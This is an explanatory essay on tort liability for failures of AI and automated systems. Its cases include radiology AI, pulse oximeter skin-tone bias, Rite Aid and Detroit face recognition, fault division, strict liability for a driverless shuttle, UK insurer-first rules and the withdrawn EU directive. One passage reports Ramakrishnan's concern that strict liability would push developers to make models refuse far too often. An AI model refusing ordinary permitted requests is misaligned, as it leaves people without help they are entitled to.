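Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when an AI system had found the bleed, but telling them how often its alerts were false more than cancelled this effect. The same information helped the radiologist less in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, suggested that people often think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

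The defence can fairly point to false alarms, since an alert that is wrong half the time is weaker evidence than one that is nearly always right. Such an alert is still a good reason to look very carefully, because it is right the other half of the time. Frequent false alarms can also lead doctors to ignore a system, and its log then records every alert they dismissed. Selbst discusses this problem in connection with drug warnings.

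The 1% figure could mislead a jury more seriously. Suppose 33 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI misses 10 of them. About 1% of its "clear" results are wrong, yet it has missed 30% of the bleeds. The patient's lawyer should ask for the share of bleeds it misses, especially in patients like her. If the AI is known to fail on implant scans, a missed bleed on one of those scans is weak evidence that the bleed was hard to see.

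How a hospital organises the work may also affect whether jurors hold a radiologist liable. In a follow-up experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes a co-author's warning that fear of contradicting AI could lead to unnecessary tests.

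Reading the scan first also makes medical sense, because radiologists do worse after seeing a wrong suggestion. But it takes extra time, so a hospital might reserve double reading for urgent scans and those in a known blind spot.

The participants answered alone after reading a short scenario, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how information about AI sways people than of how often radiologists would lose lawsuits.

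### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

Hospitals faced a similar problem with pulse oximeters long before they used AI. These devices shine red and infrared light through a finger and estimate blood oxygen from how much of each colour gets through. Skin pigment also affects the light, and the devices tend to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. Research on the problem goes back decades, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

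*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, recounts a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drew wide attention to the problem. Among patients whose oximeters read 92% to 96%, blood tests showed a true oxygen saturation below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

Race is a crude substitute for skin colour, so *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) measured skin tone directly with a light meter. The study tested five pulse oximeter models that England's National Health Service had given Covid patients to use at home, comparing more than 11,000 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with blood samples. Readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for darker than for lighter skin.

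The devices missed low oxygen much more often in patients with darker skin. A reading of 94% or lower was the signal to seek medical help. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin.

A small shift can matter this much because people act on a cutoff. Suppose patients with a true level of 92% get readings that average 92.5%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 23% of the readings will be above a cutoff of 94%. If the average rises to 94%, half will be.

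The error can also affect other diagnoses. Sleep clinics use oximeters to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that oxygen-based scoring found roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. An AI system that relied on those readings could have the same blind spot even if its own software had no faults.

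The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has responded slowly. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* describes a 2021 safety warning that listed skin pigmentation among several causes of inaccuracy, followed by expert meetings in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 the agency issued non-binding draft guidance on testing and labelling, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that finalising this guidance was still a second-tier priority in October 2026.

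That delay doesn't excuse a hospital, because it was warned about the problem in 2021. It can't sensibly stop measuring oxygen in patients with dark skin, but it can take a blood sample when a reassuring reading doesn't match a patient's symptoms, particularly if the result would decide whether she goes home. A higher cutoff for everyone would catch more cases of low oxygen but also cause more false alarms, which Martin and colleagues found were already more common in patients with lighter skin.

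Better devices may help too. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (2026) concludes that single-wavelength light sources would significantly reduce the error. Medtronic has announced FDA clearance of a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones (3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse*). As such devices become available, hospitals will find it harder to defend buying the old ones.

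In November 2023 Roots Community Health Center, a clinic in Oakland, California, sued manufacturers and sellers including Masimo, GE Healthcare, Walgreens and CVS, and asked the court to halt sales or require warnings (Roots Community Health Center, 2023). MedTech Dive reports that Medtronic settled about a year later and agreed to give its California hospital customers labels and brochures about the problem. According to Roots Community Health, several companies that sold to consumers also settled, while the case continued against others.

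That lawsuit tried to change how companies sold the devices, so the settlements did not decide whether a hospital had been negligent toward a patient. A patient suing a hospital would also have to prove that the false reading harmed her. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence for firm conclusions about racial differences in clinical harm. But a single patient's records could be much clearer, for example if a blood test an hour after the reading showed dangerously low oxygen.

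### Rite Aid's false alarms

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition without reasonable safeguards. From 2012 to 2020, cameras in hundreds of its shops compared customers with photographs of suspected shoplifters. Acting on false matches, employees followed customers, called the police or searched people, including an 11-year-old girl.

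According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid did not test the technology's accuracy before using it, fed it poor-quality images and did not track false alerts. One photograph produced more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. A supplier had expressly declined in its contract to promise that the technology was accurate, which should have prompted Rite Aid to test it.

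False alerts were also more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. A chain could find such a pattern by comparing false alerts per thousand visitors across its branches, without recording any customer's race.

Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts if few shoplifters come in. Suppose a chain has 100,000 visitors a week, 20 of whom are on its watchlist. The system recognises 18 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It produces 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly 85% of its alerts are false. Staff should therefore treat an alert as a reason to check the photograph, not as grounds for a search.

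Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC relied on a federal law against unfair business practices, not on negligence. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The test resembles the Hand formula, but the FTC could act without any customer having to prove a loss. The settlement did not compensate the people whom staff had accused.

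A shop's ignorance of a system's flaws can be more excusable if the developer gave it false assurances. In December 2024 the FTC accused the developer IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its face-recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. A shop that had reasonably believed such a claim would have a better defence than Rite Aid, at least until it saw signs of bias in its own alerts.

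### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry security image to his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. Williams, who is Black, was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody. Detroit's police chief later said that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone.

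The photographs added much less evidence than they seemed to. Face recognition software finds people who resemble the culprit, so a witness who then sees one of those people is likely to choose him. The witness may be confirming the resemblance the software found, without providing independent evidence of guilt.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing to new rules. Police may not arrest someone based solely on face recognition, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from it. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put that person's photograph in a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour and to audit cases back to 2017. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

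Williams's claims concerned unlawful arrest under the US Constitution and discrimination under Michigan law, not negligence. In an unlawful-arrest case, a court asks whether officers had probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that the person had committed the crime. Officers may also be immune unless they violated a clearly established right. A settlement doesn't set a precedent on these questions, but Detroit's rules are useful evidence of precautions a police force can take.

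Porcha Woodruff's case shows how difficult such claims can be. Detroit police arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Face recognition had suggested her as a match, and the victim then picked her photograph from a line-up. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled against her because she had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. A negligence claim might have ended differently, because she could have argued that a careful police force would not have used that line-up at all. However, American governments are often immune from ordinary negligence claims.

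Private shops don't have that immunity. In Texas in 2024, Harvey Murphy sued Macy's and the owner of Sunglass Hut, saying that a false match had led to his arrest for a robbery in Houston. He said that he was in California during the robbery and that three men sexually assaulted him in jail. A company that names someone to the police after an unreliable match could face a negligence claim in some states, as well as claims for false imprisonment or malicious prosecution. But many states protect honest reports to the police, so a claimant may have to prove more than carelessness.

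### Dividing the fault

If both the developer and the hospital have been careless, an American jury can usually assign each a percentage of the fault. Suppose a patient loses $1 million because an AI scan reader missed her disease, and the jury assigns 60% to the developer and 40% to the hospital. In some states, each pays only its own share, so the patient gets $400,000 if the developer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $1 million from the hospital, which can then seek $600,000 from the developer. English law generally takes the second approach.

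The percentages should depend heavily on who knew about the blind spot. If the developer hid the 30% miss rate, it probably bears most of the fault. Much of that fault moves to the hospital if the developer put the figure in the instructions and the hospital ignored it. Labels like those Medtronic agreed to supply protect patients only if hospitals act on them, and they make it harder for a hospital to blame the manufacturer.

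Contracts can change who finally pays. A developer may promise to reimburse the hospital, or it may cap its liability at, for example, $100,000. If that cap covers the hospital's claim for the developer's share, the hospital could pay $900,000 for an injury that was mostly the developer's fault. The cap doesn't reduce the patient's claim, because she never signed the contract. Some developers offer much better terms. Digital Diagnostics, for example, accepts liability for injuries caused by its system for detecting diabetic eye disease and carries malpractice insurance for the system.

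A village clinic may have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers. It can still treat a supplier's refusal to guarantee the product as a sign that the product may be unreliable, as Rite Aid could have done.

Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, addresses a narrower part of the problem. It divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rule applies to claims under state anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. The rule could matter to someone who lost an opportunity because a system worked badly for her racial group, but it would not govern an ordinary negligence claim by a pedestrian or patient.

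Juries may also blame the machine, which can't pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide fault in hypothetical accidents involving generative AI, such as the deletion of business data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

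In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the person using it once the AI was excluded. If people regarded the AI as its supplier's responsibility, they would have moved its whole share to the company that deployed it. The shift could partly reflect rescaling. Suppose a participant first assigns 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same proportions become about 12%, 47% and 41%. After allowing for rescaling, blame still shifted toward the victim or user in 27% of the answers.

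Even a small increase in a victim's share of the fault can be expensive. On a $1 million loss, an increase from 10% to 12% usually costs her another $20,000. In the few states that still bar any claimant who is partly at fault, an increase from zero to 2% would leave her with no compensation.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about perceptual blind spots, because none of its stories involved a missed pedestrian or a misread scan. A patient has usually done nothing a jury could blame, so the jury would be more likely to shift blame to the doctor or hospital using the system. Selbst describes a similar worry, that people will blame the nearest human operator for failures the operator could hardly have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone".

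Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. If lawmakers extended this to scan readers, the patient could recover her full $1 million from the hospital even if the jury assigned too much fault to a bankrupt developer. But a small clinic found 5% at fault might have to pay the whole sum, so it would need insurance or a developer that could afford to reimburse it.

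## Liability without fault

The shuttle company knows that sun glare will cause about 1.6 injuries next year even with the extra sensor. If reasonable care requires no further precautions, the victims cannot recover damages under negligence law.

Under strict liability, the company would pay them about $800,000 a year on average, or $20 for each glare trip. The service would still be worth running at $150 a trip, so the dispute is mainly about who should bear a loss that the company could foresee.

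### Reasons to make the deployer pay

The simplest reason for strict liability is fairness, because the company chose to run the shuttle in glare and earns money from it, while the pedestrian had no say. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack, and the English Court of Appeal made the engine's owner pay without proof of negligence. Ramakrishnan quotes the opposing view that anyone who uses a dangerous machine "should pay for the damage which it occasions". The legal theorist George Fletcher would reserve strict liability for one-sided risks. The shuttle's risk is one-sided because pedestrians pose little danger to it.

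Strict liability also gives companies a reason to take precautions that courts can't easily observe. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm that should replace an old crane but knows that nobody could easily prove it. Perception software involves hundreds of such choices. Suppose the company could prevent half its remaining glare injuries by spending $100,000 a year on labelling sunset footage more carefully. An injured pedestrian would probably never learn of that option, let alone prove that it would have prevented her injury. Under strict liability she doesn't need to, and the company still has a reason to improve the labelling because doing so saves it $400,000.

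Strict liability also gives a company a stronger reason to keep studying its blind spot. Under negligence, a company that is already careful enough has no legal reason to look for a cheaper fix. Finding one could even cost it money, because it would then have to adopt the fix or risk being found negligent. Under strict liability, eliminating the last 1.6 injuries would save the company $800,000 a year.

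### Trips that are not worth the risk

Under a negligence rule, a careful driver can still drive too much. Shavell has made this point about activity levels since *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In one of his examples, a trip costs the driver $50 in precautions and causes $70 of expected harm to others, so it is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds $120. But a careful driver pays none of the $70, and so will make any trip worth more than $50.

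Suppose 5,000 of the shuttle company's glare trips each carry one passenger who could easily wait half an hour, so each trip is worth only $12. Cancelling these trips would give up $60,000 of benefit and avoid $100,000 of harm, or one injury every five years. Strict liability gives the company a reason to cancel them. The gain is modest because the sensor has already removed most of the danger.

A court could in principle call those trips negligent, but a claimant would have to prove how little each one was worth. Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes find it negligent to carry on an activity at all, such as selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone. That is a good answer for a company deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but a weaker one for a company deciding whether to run 40,000 trips or 35,000. Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury consider a truck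 driver's choice of a longer, prettier route.

Strict liability could also make pedestrians less careful, since someone else would pay for their injuries. Shavell would keep the contributory negligence rules, and he expects the fear of being hit to influence pedestrians much more than the prospect of compensation.

### Why a known risk is easier to insure

An insurer needs to estimate how often it will have to pay, and it can base that estimate on the shuttle company's count. If injuries happen independently, a company that averages 1.6 a year has about a 20% chance of none and a 2% chance of five or more. An insurer that covers 20 such companies expects 32 injuries a year and will usually see between 21 and 43, so it can set a premium with some confidence. If the blind spot is undiscovered, the insurer has no count to use and has to guess. It also has to consider that all 20 companies may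 use the same software, because one bad update could then raise every company's injuries at once.

Premiums can encourage repairs too. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests tying them to safety standards and certification, much as car insurers offer discounts for safe driving. If an insurer charged the expected loss plus 20%, the premium for glare injuries would be $9.6 million without the sensor and $960,000 with it, so a company would save $8.64 million in premiums by spending $3 million on the sensor. Charging every shuttle the same premium would remove that incentive.

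Insurance also provides an argument against strict liability. Many victims already have health insurance, and a company's liability insurance would cover the same losses again. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this duplication could raise prices so much that strict liability leaves the people it is meant to protect worse off, even if it reduces accidents. American health insurers can often reclaim what they paid from a victim's damages, which reduces the duplication but adds legal costs. The argument is also weaker for a pedestrian who never rides the shuttle, because she doesn't pay its higher fares.

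### When the system is safer than people

A more serious objection is that strict liability could lead passengers to return to a more dangerous way of traveling. Suppose each shuttle trip in glare causes $20 of expected harm, while the same trip in a passenger's own car causes $30. Careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents they cause. If strict liability raised the shuttle's fare and 1,000 passengers drove instead, expected harm would rise from $20,000 to $30,000.

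*Liability for Robots* argues that encouraging people to switch to robots would probably cut accident costs dramatically, even if the law could do nothing to make robots safer. But the shuttle is at a disadvantage because it faces a different liability rule from cars. Shavell would hold ordinary drivers strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists as well, which would make the shuttle the cheaper choice because it causes less harm.

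The effect on fares may also be small. The company's shuttles cause about 5.4 injuries a year in all conditions, costing $2.7 million. That is $2.72 per trip over a million trips.

Ramakrishnan also argues that a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes, but can't collect all the benefits it creates, will operate less than it should. Shavell agrees that this can happen and would solve it with subsidies. If a blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings the town $1,000 of benefits that nobody pays for, the firm should pay the $5,000 and receive a $1,000 subsidy. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate such subsidies for general-purpose AI, because its uses are too varied to predict. Subsidies for shuttles are easier to calculate, since cities already subsidise buses.

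### Does product liability already cover this?

Victims can already sue the manufacturer of a defective shuttle without proving carelessness, as a deployer might point out. But if nobody could have removed the last 1.6 injuries at a sensible cost, the victims can't point to a reasonable alternative design, and in most American states their claims against the manufacturer will probably fail for much the same reason as their negligence claims against the company.

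Where the rules overlap, the law has to determine who finally pays. The deployer could compensate the victim and then recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was defective. That would spare the victim a technical dispute, but a small deployer would need insurance to cover the compensation until the manufacturer reimbursed it.

### Ramakrishnan's case for developing negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks courts should develop negligence law instead of replacing it. Much of the argument concerns general-purpose models. A model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine, for example, could help thousands of people and occasionally help someone harm themselves. If the developer had to pay for every such injury, it would have a reason to make the model refuse far too often.

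Another concern is that bankruptcy limits a developer's losses to what it owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion chooses among three safety programmes to guard against a possible $200 billion catastrophe. Its expected loss is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion rather than $200 billion.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus developer's expected loss under strict liability |
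|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic programme. Under negligence, the advanced programme costs it only $50 million if a court would accept that programme as reasonable care. This partly supports Ramakrishnan's argument. The comprehensive programme would be best for society, since its extra $150 million avoids $800 million of expected harm, but if courts required it, the developer would still do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. The injuries a shuttle company causes are much smaller, and compulsory insurance could cover them.

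The most useful proposal for someone hurt by a blind spot is a "malfunction doctrine". If an AI system clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, a jury could find negligence without further evidence of what the company did wrong. A van that drives into a woman on a crossing seems a clear example of such a failure. A stronger version of the doctrine would require the company to prove that it had been careful.

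The malfunction doctrine would help most with obscure blind spots. In the earlier example, a company could spend $800,000 on testing and fixing its vans or ignore $2 million of injuries. If victims recover only 30% of their losses, the injuries cost the company $600,000, which is less than testing and fixing the vans. If the doctrine raised that share to 60%, the injuries would cost the company $1.2 million, and testing and fixing the vans would be cheaper. But the doctrine would not compensate the victims of residual risk, because the shuttle company could defend itself with its records of the sensor and the injuries it prevents.

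Negligence trials also reveal how companies behave. Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that harm to a company's reputation deters it more than paying damages does, and evidence that lawsuits have helped start car recalls. The *Benavides* trial publicised the driver's 23 earlier Autopilot shutdowns. Strict liability gives claimants less reason to look for such evidence, though many would still want it to support claims for punitive damages. Settlements can keep the evidence secret under either rule.

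Ramakrishnan also doubts that strict liability would make companies more willing to test. If a victim only has to prove that a system caused her injury, evidence of causation becomes more dangerous to the company. This worry is persuasive for a scan reader, because a patient may never learn that it missed her tumour, but less so for a van, because nobody doubts what hit the woman. Ramakrishnan concludes that neither rule is enough and wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers of the most advanced AI investigate its risks.

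### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey argue that AI calls for a greater variety of liability rules, not one rule for all AI. They observe that the common law has moved in the opposite direction over several centuries, from many separate rules toward a nearly uniform standard of care. They think the difficulty of seeing inside an AI system matters less than many scholars suppose, since a court can often judge a company's conduct or a product's design without knowing why the system acted as it did. They also argue that the availability of insurance should influence how much liability is reasonable.

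Their approach could justify strict liability for a shuttle fleet, because the fleet's risk can be measured and falls on strangers. Strict liability is harder to justify for the hospital's AI scan reader, because on ordinary scans it misses half as many cases as doctors do. If the hospital had to pay for every miss by the AI but only for careless misses by doctors, it might go back to using doctors. A negligence rule avoids that and still makes the hospital liable for using the AI on the kinds of scans it is known to misread.

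The disadvantage is that lawyers will argue about which rule applies. For example, a company whose shuttles use a general-purpose model to interpret a police officer's hand signals could claim whichever category suited it. If the boundaries are unclear, a company also can't tell in advance how much a repair would save it.

### Britain makes the insurer pay first

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already imposes this kind of liability on the insurer when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The woman on the crossing would not need the test results or an expert on cameras to claim. If the vehicle is uninsured, its owner generally pays. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that a victim who was partly to blame may receive less, and that the insurer can recover from anyone else who is liable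 under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

The scheme began in April 2021 but covers only vehicles on a list that the Department for Transport must publish, so it excludes scan readers and a hospital's linen robot.

For residual risk, the insurer may have nobody to recover from, so it will pass the cost to fleets through premiums. Where there is a defect, the insurer is better placed than a single injured pedestrian to pursue the manufacturer, because an insurer that has paid for a dozen collisions at sunset can spot the pattern and afford an expert. The Act also encourages owners to install updates. If an owner fails to install one that they know, or ought to know, is critical to safety, the policy may let the insurer reclaim from the owner what it paid to a victim.

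### Why driving is not "abnormally dangerous"

American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, but that rule fits driverless vehicles poorly. Under Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting with explosives is the standard example.

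A claimant injured by the shuttle would struggle to meet either of these requirements. With the sensor, the shuttle injures someone on 1 glare trip in 25,000, and a court might not consider that risk highly significant. The Restatement gives driving as an example of common usage. The claimant could argue that driving by computer is still unusual, but that argument gets weaker as more companies do it. Claimants could therefore lose the protection of strict liability as the number of injuries grows.

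Shavell thinks the second condition is a mistake. If keeping a venomous snake were as dangerous to neighbours as driving is to cyclists, the law would hold the few snake owners liable without fault, but not the millions of drivers. He traces the condition to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938, and says he found no other country that uses it. In France, a leading case from 1930 held a department store liable after its delivery truck hit a girl, although nobody could prove that the driver had been careless, and French shops still make deliveries.

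England's version, the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), would not help the woman either. It covers dangerous things that escape from someone's land, such as water from a reservoir, and English courts no longer apply it to personal injury.

Removing the condition would give fleets a stronger reason to reduce injuries to pedestrians, but it would do less for collisions between two automated cars. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines a crash in which each owner loses $25,000. If each compensates the other, each still ends up $25,000 poorer, as if there were no liability, although the crash cost $50,000 in total. He proposes that each owner pay $25,000 to the state instead, so that each bears the full $50,000. The owners would then need their own insurance, because neither would receive compensation.

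### The directive that the EU withdrew

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would instead have kept the requirement of fault and made fault easier to prove.

A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and presumed a breach of duty if the company refused. Once a claimant had proved fault, the court could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. A patient whose hospital had used a scan reader on implant scans might have obtained the hospital's records and avoided a difficult argument about what went wrong inside the software. Victims of residual risk would still have received nothing, because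 there was no fault to prove.

The disclosure rule would have made it harder for companies to benefit from hiding test results, though a company that never ran the tests would have had nothing to disclose. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The new product liability directive makes it easier to obtain evidence from manufacturers, but a patient suing a hospital for negligence still depends on national rules of proof.
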